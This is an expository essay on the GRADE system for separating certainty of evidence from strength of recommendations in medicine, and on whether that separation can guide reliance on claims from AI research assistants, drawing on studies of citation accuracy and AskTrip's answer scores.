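# Matching the certainty of AI-derived claims to the strength of decisions they support

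## Two separate judgements: how sure a panel is and how firmly it advises

An AI-derived claim is a statement about the world that an AI model produces and someone offers as a reason for a decision. For example, a doctor whose patients are recovering from an illness that tends to come back might ask an AI research assistant about a drug. The assistant replies that patients who stay on it have a lower risk of relapse. This leaves two questions: how sure anyone can be that the drug lowers the risk of relapse, and whether these patients should take it.

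How sure a panel is that a drug prevents relapse can differ from how firmly it advises taking the drug. Twenty well-run trials might show that the drug works, but if it prevents relapse in only two patients in a hundred and makes most patients drowsy, many sensible people would turn it down. If the evidence is only a few case reports, but relapse is often fatal and the drug is cheap and has mild side effects, many people would reasonably take it.

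Medicine has a procedure for judging how sure a panel is separately from how firmly it advises, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Its main users are the guideline panels that advise doctors and patients. These panels read the research on a medical question, so that each doctor need not do it alone, and publish recommendations. *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* (GRADE Working Group, 2004) describes panel members as people with access to the evidence, an understanding of the clinical problem and of research methods, and enough time to think. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) lists methodologists, health economists and a team of reviewers among the people who support a panel.

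A panel that follows GRADE attaches two ratings to its advice. The certainty of evidence is how sure the panel is about an effect. The strength of recommendation is how firmly it advises an action.

### Why one grade was not enough

Earlier schemes tended to present a single judgement as two grades, one for the evidence and one for the advice. In 1979, a Canadian national task force on periodic health examinations made an early attempt to grade medical advice. Its scheme graded evidence only by the type of study, according to Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004) in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*. Randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, counted as good evidence. Studies that only observe treated and untreated people counted as fair, and expert opinion as poor. The grade of the advice followed directly from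 the grade of the evidence, so good evidence meant an A, a strong recommendation.

The scheme was easy to learn, but it left out a lot. A small, badly designed trial could earn the top level just because it was a trial. More seriously, the scheme did not require anyone to weigh benefits against harms and costs. The relapse drug, with twenty trials behind it, would get an A even though it causes drowsiness, and a doctor who read the A would suppose that every patient should have the drug.

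Schünemann, Fretheim and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review for the World Health Organization, found that many later schemes still called a recommendation strong because the evidence was good, without explicitly considering the balance of benefits and downsides. The schemes had also multiplied. The GRADE Working Group (2004) pointed out that the same recommendation could be labelled "II-2, B" in one system, "C+, 1" in another, and "strong evidence, strongly recommended" in a third.

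The working group had begun in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people who wanted to fix this. Its members first examined six prominent schemes. Twelve assessors scored each scheme on twelve criteria, such as clarity and whether different users would arrive at the same grade, but they agreed poorly with one another. The scores were weak evidence because the assessors had no training in the criteria and most of them had helped to build one of the schemes under review. The discussion afterwards was more useful, and led Atkins and colleagues to conclude that guidelines should present judgements about the quality of the evidence separately from judgements about benefits and harms. GRADE has separated the two from the start, and the handbook calls this its defining feature.

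There is little evidence that separating the two judgements helps anyone. The 2006 review found no published study that compared graded with ungraded recommendations. It cited only three small unpublished studies, which suggested that users preferred grades, but these bear more on grading in general than on the separation. The case for separating the judgements is mainly logical, since a single letter grade cannot show both if they can vary independently.

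That argument has persuaded many organisations. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 in over 20 countries use or endorse the scheme. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, introduced a shorter restatement of the method because twenty years of papers had left the guidance poorly organised and partly out of date. The restatement still treats the two judgements as separate steps.

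### How sure: four levels, one outcome at a time

GRADE has four levels of certainty. Schünemann and colleagues define them in the handbook by the likely distance between the estimate and the truth.

| Certainty | What the panel believes about the true effect |
|---|---|
| High | It lies close to the estimate; the panel is very confident of this |
| Moderate | It is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
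| Low | It may be substantially different from the estimate |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different from the estimate |

The working group has since defined certainty of evidence more precisely, as how sure a panel is that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. The change matters because a panel's certainty has to be about a specific claim.

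Baricitinib, a drug for severe COVID-19, is an example. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) reproduces the World Health Organization's summary of four randomised trials with 10,815 patients. With standard care, 130 patients in every 1,000 died. With baricitinib the estimate was 110, or 20 fewer, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that the data leave plausible) ran from 30 fewer deaths to 8 fewer. If the question is whether the drug prevents any deaths, the whole interval favours it. A panel that set its threshold at ten deaths prevented per 1,000 could be less sure on the same data, because the interval includes effects on both sides of that threshold.

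The summary also gives a separate certainty rating for each patient outcome. The rating was high for death but moderate for the need for mechanical ventilation, because that estimate was less precise. Ratings can differ between outcomes even within one set of studies. In trials where the staff know who received the drug, that knowledge can influence a judgement about whether a patient has had a stroke, but it can hardly affect a count of deaths. A panel therefore rates all the relevant evidence on each outcome together. The rating starts higher for randomised trials than for observational studies, and the panel then adjusts it, usually downwards, for reasons such as bias or imprecision.

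A panel needs one overall rating of certainty before it can advise, usually the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. It can set aside an outcome that turns out not to matter to the decision. The handbook's example is statins for people at high risk of heart disease. The evidence was of high certainty for heart attacks, strokes and side effects, but only moderate for coronary deaths. Since fewer heart attacks and strokes are reason enough for most people to take a statin, the panel could rate the overall certainty as high, provided an increase in deaths was very unlikely.

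The research assistant's sentence, "The drug lowers relapse," concerns only one outcome. A panel would have listed all the outcomes that matter to patients before looking at any studies. It would have kept a row in its table for each, even those with no data, so that readers could see what is unknown. Readers can't tell from a sentence about relapse that drowsiness has been left out. The sentence also wouldn't count as evidence just because it came from a knowledgeable source. Under GRADE, even an expert's opinion is an interpretation of evidence rather than a category of it, so a panel would ask what evidence the expert was interpreting.

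### How firmly: strong and conditional

A panel can recommend for or against an action, and either recommendation can be strong or conditional. The strength reflects how confident the panel is that the desirable consequences outweigh the undesirable ones across the intended patients. Under *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a strong recommendation requires desirable consequences that clearly outweigh the undesirable ones.

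*GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) advises panels to reserve strong recommendations for cases where they expect nearly everyone who understood the evidence to choose the same way. Folate in pregnancy is an example, because it prevents a catastrophic defect in the baby, costs little and has no proven adverse effects. A conditional recommendation fits when most informed people would accept the advice but a substantial number would not. The standard example is chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer, because some women judge that a small gain in survival is not worth the suffering.

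For a patient, a strong recommendation means that nearly everyone in the same position would want the treatment, and a conditional one means that refusing it is a normal choice. When a recommendation is strong, clinicians can keep the discussion of options short and work on whatever stops the patient from following it. When it is conditional, they should have a longer conversation to find out what the patient values, perhaps with a formal decision aid. Policymakers can usually adopt a strong recommendation as policy and check whether hospitals comply. A conditional one needs debate among the people it affects, and different regions may reasonably settle on different policies. In that case, a health authority can fairly measure whether doctors informed their patients and helped them choose, rather than compliance.

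The handbook warns courts, insurers and review committees against applying even a strong recommendation automatically, because no guideline can anticipate every patient's circumstances.

Conditional recommendations used to be called "weak", and many guidelines still use that word. Some panels dislike it because readers confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence, a confusion GRADE was meant to end. Better wording may not solve the problem, since Andrews and colleagues report a randomised trial in which three pairs of phrases, including the pair "we recommend" and "we suggest", conveyed the two strengths about equally well.

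A panel can be very sure of a treatment's effect and still recommend it only conditionally, as with long-term treatment after a blood clot. Someone who has had a first clot in a deep vein, with no obvious cause, takes the blood thinner warfarin for some months and must then decide whether to continue. High-quality randomised trials show that continuing reduces the risk of another clot. It also raises the risk of bleeding and requires regular blood tests throughout. The effect is hardly in doubt, but patients differ in how they weigh a clot against a bleed and the nuisance of testing. More trials would not change that, so the handbook advises panels to make the recommendation conditional.

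Values can even reverse the direction of advice. Two panels within one guideline project used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug, in people with diseased arteries. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel and explained that it set a high value on a small reduction in strokes. The panel for disease of the limb arteries recommended aspirin because it set a high value on avoiding large expense for a small gain. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, given that each panel stated its values. A companion article, *GRADE guidelines 15: going from evidence to recommendation*, applies the physician John Eisenberg's maxim "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions" to such differences.

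Panels can also advise firmly when certainty is low. They strongly recommend rapid antibiotics in severe infection, for example, despite low-certainty evidence that speed helps. Such cases are exceptions, and Lima and colleagues tell clinicians to treat a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence as a red flag unless one of a few special circumstances applies. The two judgements are separate but related, because panels consider certainty when deciding how strongly to recommend something, along with the balance of benefits and harms, the spread of patients' values, and cost.

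### The same two questions about generated claims

The AI research assistant in the opening example runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers train the model to do this on very large amounts of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some assistants search the web or a library of papers before they answer, others rely only on what the model retains from training, and the same assistant may do either on different occasions. Readers cannot always tell from the wording which it did. An assistant may write "The drug lowers relapse" in the same tone whether the claim rests on twenty trials, one case report or no evidence.

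The answer may also combine the two judgements. Under GRADE, the people who review the evidence normally stop after rating its certainty and leave the advice to a panel. A language model has no such stopping point unless someone builds one in. Asked about the relapse drug, it may report the effect and tell the patient to keep taking the tablets in the same sentence. That sentence gives the doctor less information than the 1979 scheme did, which at least showed what kind of study the A was based on.

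One remedy would be graded reliance, in which a claim can support weaker or stronger decisions depending on how certain it is and how much harm an error would do. For instance, a doctor might search the literature because of an AI assistant's claim but refuse to change a prescription on that basis. GRADE offers tested terms for this and rules for moving from certainty to action, but it was designed for bodies of research that a panel can inspect. Can the same separation between certainty and action guide how far people rely on AI-generated claims, and which parts of GRADE would still apply?

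## How a panel lowers its certainty rating

A panel rating the evidence on the relapse drug starts at high certainty if the studies are randomised trials, and at low if researchers only compared people who happened to take the drug with people who did not. It then considers five reasons to lower the rating: risk of bias, publication bias, inconsistency, imprecision and indirectness (a mismatch between the question studied and the one the panel must decide). Each can lower it by one level, and some by two. A few features of non-randomised evidence can also raise the rating.

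A panel cannot rate certainty without a precise question. In *Core GRADE 1*, the overview of the seven-article restatement of the method, Guyatt (2025) tells panels to first specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome.

Non-randomised studies start at low certainty because people who choose to take a drug tend to differ from people who don't. They may be younger or less ill. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but others may remain, a problem known as residual confounding. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this problem common enough to rate all such studies low from the start. Studies that follow only treated patients nearly always end up at very low certainty, since nobody knows how those patients would have fared untreated.

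The one exception is for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. In a database of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies, 1.64 patients per 1,000 were hospitalized with intestinal bleeding within 30 days, and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforation. Few people suffer either in an ordinary month, so a comparison group would add almost nothing, and Guyatt and colleagues rate these figures as highly as those from rigorous trials.

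### Weak trials and missing trials

Bias is a systematic departure from the true effect. To judge the risk of bias, reviewers check each trial for known weaknesses. They ask whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, whether patients, staff or assessors knew who had received what, and how many patients have no recorded outcome. They then label the whole trial as at low or high risk of bias, which requires deciding how many weaknesses make a trial high risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set this threshold at one, two and three weaknesses, and they regard any threshold above two as questionable.

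Next, the reviewers look at how much each trial contributes to the pooled result, a weighted average in which larger trials usually count for more. If high-risk trials supply most of the weight (the suggested cut-offs are 55% and 65%), the panel normally lowers the rating. In a review of the antibiotic azithromycin for gum disease, the only low-risk trial had 28 patients and 15% of the weight, so the rating went down.

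If low-risk trials supply a substantial share of the evidence, the reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk trials. Nine trials tested steroids in patients admitted to hospital with pneumonia. The six high-risk trials suggested that steroids shortened the stay by 4.4 days, and the three low-risk trials suggested 1.0 day. The reviewers used only the low-risk estimate and did not lower the certainty rating. If the two groups had agreed, they would have kept all nine trials and not lowered the rating, because the weaknesses in the high-risk trials would appear to have had little effect on the results.

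A panel also considers the likely direction of bias. In trials that added the malaria drug primaquine to an existing treatment, staff who knew who was taking it would have been inclined to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no clear increase in adverse events. The lack of blinding made that result more believable, so the reviewers did not lower the rating.

Core GRADE's decision path for risk of bias ends with the panel either rating certainty down or leaving it unchanged. Under the fuller GRADE scheme, the panel can also call the limitations "very serious" and lower the rating by two levels.

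Publication bias arises when researchers, journals or sponsors leave disappointing results unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite a comparison of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the journal literature. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, but 22 of those were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published paper would therefore have seen almost no unfavorable results.

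Panels rarely have a regulator's files, so they look for indirect signs of missing trials. One sign is evidence that consists of small, industry-funded trials, such as 11 trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, none with more than 234 participants. Another is a lopsided funnel plot, a chart of each trial's result against its precision. Small trials should scatter evenly around the average, so a gap where small unfavourable trials should be suggests that some are missing. However, small trials can also show better results for other reasons, and the statistical tests for lopsidedness need at least ten trials and can miss it or falsely detect it. Panels using Core GRADE therefore choose only between "undetected" and "strongly suspected", and they lower the certainty rating by one level if they choose the second.

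### Trials that disagree

An average can hide large differences between trials. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two invented sets of four trials each. Both sets give nearly the same pooled result, about a quarter fewer bad outcomes with treatment. In the first set, every trial is close to that figure. In the second, two trials show the risk falling by more than half and two show it rising, by 17% and 25%. A panel would lower its certainty rating only for the second set.

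To judge inconsistency, the panel looks at a chart of all the trials and checks how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates lie on the same side of the panel's chosen threshold. Many reviewers also use I², the share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. Guyatt and colleagues warn against fixed cut-offs for I², because it can be very high when large, precise trials differ by amounts too small to change anyone's decision.

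For outcomes that either happen or don't, the panel compares relative effects. A drug that cuts relapses by a third tends to do so in most groups of patients, but it prevents relapse in ten of every hundred patients where relapse is common and only one in a hundred where it is rare. Comparing those absolute figures would show disagreement in almost every case.

Before rating down, the panel checks whether a difference between patients or treatments explains the disagreement. It should have written down its hypotheses in advance, ideally no more than three, and predicted the direction of each. In trials of beta blockers for heart failure, the risk of death fell by a further 18% for every five beats per minute that treatment slowed the heart. Chance was an unlikely explanation (P = 0.006), but the researchers had tested 12 hypotheses and compared different trials rather than doses within one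 trial. Guyatt and colleagues give the explanation moderate credibility. When an explanation is at least that credible, the panel normally rates each group separately. If the disagreement remains unexplained, the panel rates down one level. Guyatt and colleagues consider a case for rating down two levels so unusual that users need not worry about it.

### Imprecision and the chosen threshold

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. It depends on what the panel wants to be sure of, so *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has panels first choose a threshold, either the null (no effect) or the minimal important difference (the smallest change in an outcome that patients would regard as important). If the pooled estimate exceeds the minimal important difference, the panel rates how sure it is that the effect is important. If the estimate falls short, the panel rates how sure it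 is that there is little or no effect.

A panel rates down mainly when the confidence interval crosses the threshold. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, treatment led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. As with baricitinib, the rating depends on the threshold. A panel that sets it at 5 deaths per 1,000 has no reason to rate down, while one that sets it at 10 lowers the rating by one level.

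A panel usually lowers its rating by two levels when the interval around the estimated effect includes both an important benefit and an important harm. One review compared a reduced with a standard dose of steroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 with the reduced dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the panel treats a difference of 10 deaths per 1,000 as important, the certainty rating for those trials starts at high and falls to low before the panel considers any other fault.

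GRADE also attaches standard wording to each level. At high certainty a treatment "improves" an outcome, at moderate it "likely" does, at low it "may", and at very low the panel is "very uncertain". Guyatt and colleagues suggest that panels who can't decide whether to lower a rating by one level or two should ask whether "likely" or "may" sounds right. The advice is practical but a little circular, since the wording is meant to follow from the rating. The research assistant's sentence, "The drug lowers relapse", has the form GRADE reserves for high certainty.

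A narrow interval can also mislead when there are few patients. Early trials sometimes report spectacular effects that later trials fail to repeat. If the effect is implausibly large (a relative reduction of more than 40%, or perhaps 30%), the panel therefore checks the total number of patients against the optimal information size. This is the number that a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. By convention, the planner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. For an outcome that affects a share p₁ of untreated patients and p₂ of treated patients, a standard formula for the number in each group is

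n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose that 20% of untreated patients relapse and the planner wants to detect a fall of a quarter, to 15%. The formula gives about 900 patients per group, or 1,800 in all. If the trials of the relapse drug reported that it halved relapses but included only 300 patients in total, the panel would rate down, even if the confidence interval were well clear of the threshold. It would consider rating down two levels if the upper limit of the relative risk were at least three times the lower limit. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as pain, a rule of thumb is 800 patients in total.

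Since 2017, the GRADE working group has defined certainty in relation to a chosen threshold or range. The group also used to sort thresholds by how much of a decision's context went into choosing them, under labels such as "minimally contextualised". *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025), which is GRADE Guidance 41, dropped those labels because they had confused users and led to inconsistencies between the group's own papers. The 2017 definition and the advice to consider context still apply, but panels now simply state the threshold or range they chose.

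### One set of trials, several ratings

Thirteen trials with a total of 959 patients tested injections of painkiller around the joint after knee replacement. Patients marked their pain on a 100 mm scale. Results ranged from no difference to 36 mm less pain. The pooled estimate was 14 mm less, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.6 mm, and I² was about 95%. Suppose the panel has no concerns about bias, missing trials or indirectness, so the rating starts at high and only inconsistency and imprecision can lower it.

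| Threshold | Claim under rating | Pooled interval | Individual trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The injection reduces pain | Clear of threshold | 12 of 13 show some relief | High |
| 5 mm | It reduces pain by an important amount | Clear of threshold | 12 of 13 reach 5 mm | High |
| 10 mm | It reduces pain by an important amount | Crosses threshold | 8 of 13 reach 10 mm | Moderate or low |
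| 20 mm | It makes little or no important difference | Clear of threshold | 4 of 13 reach 20 mm | High or moderate |

Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues work through the first and third rows, and applying the same rules gives the other two. With no effect as the threshold, the high I² is irrelevant, because nearly all the trials found an effect in the same direction. With 10 mm as the threshold, five trials fall short and eight do not, so the panel rates down to moderate for inconsistency. The pooled interval also extends below 10 mm, so the rule for imprecision, applied literally, would lower the rating a second level, to low. A panel could reasonably decline to do this, since the interval is wide largely because the trials' results differ, and rating down again would count the same problem twice.

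With a threshold of 20 mm, the claim itself changes because the estimate is now too small to matter. The panel would be fairly sure that the injection does too little, based on the same 13 trials that made it sure the injection works. So "high-certainty evidence" means little unless the threshold is stated. A surgeon could cite the rating correctly to a patient who wants to know whether the relief will be noticeable, and still mislead that patient. The later discussion of decisions covers who should choose the threshold and whether that choice brings values into a judgement about evidence.

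### Rating up

A panel can raise its rating of non-randomised evidence above low if the evidence has no further faults. The most common reason is a large effect. The panel considers adding one level if treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues base these cut-offs on modelling studies, which found that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce a doubling and very unlikely to produce a fivefold change. For example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough for one extra level. Some treatments, such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, work so quickly and dramatically that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile.

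A dose-response gradient, in which the effect grows with the dose, can also raise the rating, but it can be misleading. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to develop pancreatic cancer. Smoking was the cause, and heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

The older handbook by Schünemann and colleagues lists a third reason, which applies when any remaining confounding would have worked against the result. If treated patients were sicker to begin with and still did better, the true benefit is probably at least as large as it looks.

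### Whether raters agree

Two panels with the same evidence should reach similar ratings. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested this with 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group, who rated the evidence on 16 outcomes after two training exercises. Each rater recorded an overall impression before applying GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability rose from 0.31 for first impressions to 0.66 with GRADE among students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members. Discussion between pairs of raters did not improve it further.

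The gain is large, and the students did almost as well as the members. But everyone gave their impression first and their GRADE rating second, so some of the gain may come from looking at the evidence for longer. The authors also included leading developers of GRADE.

Results from ordinary use are less encouraging. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE to three large reviews from their own centre, on a lung infection in infants, torn shoulder tendons and hip fractures. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in the first review and 0.18 in the third. It could not be calculated for the second, where the reviewers agreed 58% of the time. Agreement on imprecision was low throughout, at around 0.2, because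 the reviewers had no settled threshold for many outcomes and were unsure how to set an optimal information size. They also disagreed about whether "very low" meant poor evidence or none.

Those reviewers worked with older guidance, and Core GRADE's explicit steps for imprecision address several of their complaints. I found no test of whether the new steps improve agreement.

 

Later figures fall between those from these two studies. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023) summarises the research and puts agreement on overall ratings between fair and substantial, depending partly on raters' experience. One study it cites found that imprecision was among the reasons raters agreed on most, the opposite of what Hartling and colleagues found.

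These results bear on the common objection that GRADE ratings are subjective. Schünemann and colleagues concede in the handbook that GRADE does not remove judgement and that competent people will sometimes disagree, but they reply that it makes each judgement explicit, so that others can see and dispute it. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* gives the same defence. This defence is fair for readers who can see the judgements. If one panel rates the evidence on knee injections high and another rates it moderate, such a reader can trace the difference to a threshold of 10 mm. A reader who sees only the word "moderate" cannot, and has to trust that another panel would have chosen the same word.

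### Whether high ratings hold up

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Since the true effect of a treatment is rarely known, researchers test the ratings by checking whether estimates remain stable as new trials are published. This test is imperfect because an estimate can be stable but wrong if every trial shares the same bias.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, had rated high. They made 160 partial summaries by cutting each body of evidence back to its earliest trials. Thirteen professional reviewers, working in pairs and unaware of the final results, graded the summaries with a close variant of GRADE. An estimate counted as stable if its size and statistical significance stayed much the same in the full evidence.

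In the team's survey, users of reviews expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to hold, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected no more than 33% of the lowest-rated estimates to hold, but 54% did on the strictest definition. The team also calculated how often an estimate that held had a better grade than one that changed. The result was between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 expected by chance.

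That is a poor result, though the study's design contributed to it. Only 17 of the 160 summaries received a high grade, so the shortfall among high grades comes from just four or five estimates. Every summary also came from a body of evidence that later earned a high rating. Early results on such questions may be unusually likely to hold up, which would make the low grades look too harsh.

Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, avoided that selection by comparing 207 Cochrane reviews with later updates of the same reviews. The odds that evidence first rated low or very low moved up to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds that evidence first rated moderate or high moved down to low or very low. These are changes in the rating rather than in the estimate, and some upward drift is expected because new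 trials usually make evidence more precise.

The researchers found no systematic difference in effect size between evidence that had gained certainty and evidence that had lost it, and concluded that appraisal methods urgently need refinement. However, only 16 reviews had lost certainty, and the interval for that group was wide enough to include a twofold difference in either direction.

The clearest figures come from *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), which followed the estimates in 150 Cochrane reviews through later updates.

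| First rating | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty estimates hardly changed. Below that level, stability didn't follow the order of the ratings, and very low certainty evidence was as stable as moderate-certainty evidence. A high rating therefore helps predict stability, while the differences between the other three ratings may help little.

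The 2024 results complicate another objection, that four categories are too coarse. They suggest that finer categories would not help unless raters could first tell the existing ones apart. The four categories do discard detail. A panel might rate down when weak trials supply 56% of the weight but not when they supply 54%, and the two ratings would differ by a whole level. Guyatt and colleagues accept that such close calls occur and ask panels to point them out. They also argue that extra thresholds, for moderate and large effects, proved hard to use and added little of importance.

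The most fundamental objection concerns the arithmetic. GRADE gives no derivation of why a wide interval should lower the rating by the same single level as a set of badly blinded trials, or why two faults should lower it twice as much as one. Some parts have independent support, such as the modelling behind the rule for large effects, but others rest on convention. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues say nobody knows, or is ever likely to know, how often a risk of bias produces actual bias.

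Hartling and colleagues raised a related doubt about the starting levels, because a careful study that follows two groups forward and adjusts for their differences starts no higher than a crude before-and-after comparison. GRADE's developers answer that residual confounding threatens even the careful study. They also allow teams to use a tool called ROBINS-I, which assesses confounding in each study and should lead to the same final rating. They add that many teams find the tool difficult and use it incorrectly.

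The 2024 study offers some evidence that limitations add up. Estimates with no recorded limitation kept their direction and significance 93% of the time, compared with 75% for those with one limitation, 68% with two and 62% with three. A simple count of limitations ordered the evidence more sensibly than GRADE's own levels did, but it treats all limitations as equal, so it cannot show whether each deserves the same penalty.

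## What is being rated when the claim comes from a model

A guideline panel rates a body of studies. When an AI research assistant writes "The drug lowers relapse", someone could rate the studies it cites, how accurately the sentence reflects them, or how often the assistant has been right on questions of the same kind.

An AI assistant can misreport strong evidence or accurately report weak evidence. Suppose it says that a drug prevents relapses and cites a review of twenty sound trials, but the review found that the drug shortens relapses without preventing any. The claim is false even though the evidence is strong. Suppose instead that it writes, "Two case reports describe patients who stayed well on the drug", and the reports do describe such patients. That sentence matches its source, but two case reports are very weak evidence. If a hospital has checked 500 of the assistant's earlier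 answers about drugs and found 480 correct, or 96%, that figure applies equally to both answers, so the doctor can't use it to decide which one to distrust. When the assistant cites nothing, though, the doctor has only its record to judge by.

GRADE's developers designed it to rate studies. It has no step for checking that a sentence matches its source, because a panel normally reads the studies and writes its own sentences.

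### Two scores for one answer

Trip Database runs a search engine for medical research and AskTrip, a tool that answers clinicians' questions with a written summary of the evidence it finds. In April 2026 the company announced a two-part score for these answers, with each part rated from 1 to 3. Evidence Strength, which is loosely based on GRADE, reflects the type of study, the consistency of the results and how directly they bear on the question, and is lower for trials, reviews and guidelines with known faults. Answer Quality reflects whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions.

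The company's example was a question about whether 10% salicylic acid ointment in yellow soft paraffin differs from ordinary petroleum jelly. Evidence Strength was 1 because the nearest article AskTrip found concerned another concentration and an unrelated condition. Answer Quality was 3 because the answer covered what the acid does and included the caveat that there was no direct comparison, a difference between the two ratings that a single score would have hidden.

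AskTrip later displayed an overall rating as well, which misled a clinician and a medical student. The clinician had asked about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis, and AskTrip answered cautiously that the evidence was limited and indirect, with a green box labelled "Good" beside the answer. Trip Database (2026) reported that both readers at first took the green as support for the therapy, although it expressed confidence in the cautious answer. A little over a week later, Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) announced that the company had removed the coloured overall score and now showed the two ratings separately. This is a single anecdote, but the readers mistook a judgement about an answer for advice to act, a confusion that GRADE's separate ratings should prevent.

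Neither of AskTrip's scores covers its track record, but the company has published one. Trip Database's *What scaling taught us about AskTrip* (2025) reports that staff reviewed about 1,500 answers by hand and counted 13 clear failures, just under 1%. They suspected that a similar number were not quite good enough. Many users of AI tools never get this much information, although the people who built the tool also decided what counted as a failure.

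### How often claims match their sources

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. It distinguishes this from citing a real source that doesn't support the claim.

The second failure appears to be more common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. As the limit on search steps rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

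These percentages are probably too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant to attribute to that source. A language model also judged the citations, although people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. An earlier benchmark, which used different systems and a different method, found that 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims. Newer models have since replaced the ones Onweller and colleagues tested. The gap between citing a paper on the right topic and citing one that supports the claim is harder to dismiss, because it appeared within one study. A doctor who follows a link to a paper about the relapse drug still has to read it to learn whether the drug lowers relapse.

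### GRADE's guidance for modelled evidence

GRADE's guidance on claims from models concerns models of a different kind. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2020) covers quantitative mathematical models that describe or predict something about health. Some represent causes, such as how an infection spreads, some predict outcomes from data without representing the causes, and some combine the two approaches. The guidance excludes statistical models that estimate associations, such as those that pool trials. Panels use models when nobody can measure the answer directly, for example when a treatment's effects take decades to appear.

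The simplest model in the guidance is a multiplication. Suppose trials show that the relapse drug cuts the risk of relapse by a third, and one clinic's records suggest that 30% of untreated patients relapse. Multiplying the two gives 10 fewer relapses per 100 patients. That figure could be wrong because the clinic's records are unrepresentative, or because the drug works less well in patients at such high risk, which would make the multiplication invalid. Certainty in the output therefore depends on the certainty of the inputs and on the credibility of the model, meaning how well its makers designed and checked it.

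Brozek and colleagues cap the overall rating at the lowest rating among the inputs to which the output is sensitive. Modellers find those inputs by changing one at a time and seeing how much the result changes. For example, if only 15% of untreated patients relapse, the drug prevents 5 relapses per 100 instead of 10. The poor quality of the clinic's records therefore matters if a panel wants to know whether the drug prevents at least 8, but can largely be ignored if the panel only wants to know whether it prevents any.

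Under the guidance, researchers should ideally build a single model for the question at hand. If that is impractical, they should look for an existing model, compare it with a description of the ideal model written beforehand, and adapt it if necessary. They rate each of the model's outputs separately, using all the usual GRADE criteria.

When nobody can tell which of several models is best, researchers may have to use them all. They rate each model, then the set as a whole, and lower the overall rating if the results differ by an important amount that they can't explain. In one case, several models of the same HIV treatment programme all predicted fewer new infections. Brozek and colleagues warn against counting one model several times because different teams ran it with different inputs. The same warning applies to two AI assistants built on one language model. Brozek and colleagues offer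 only an outline, and in 2020 they had not yet worked out how to combine judgements about bias across models.

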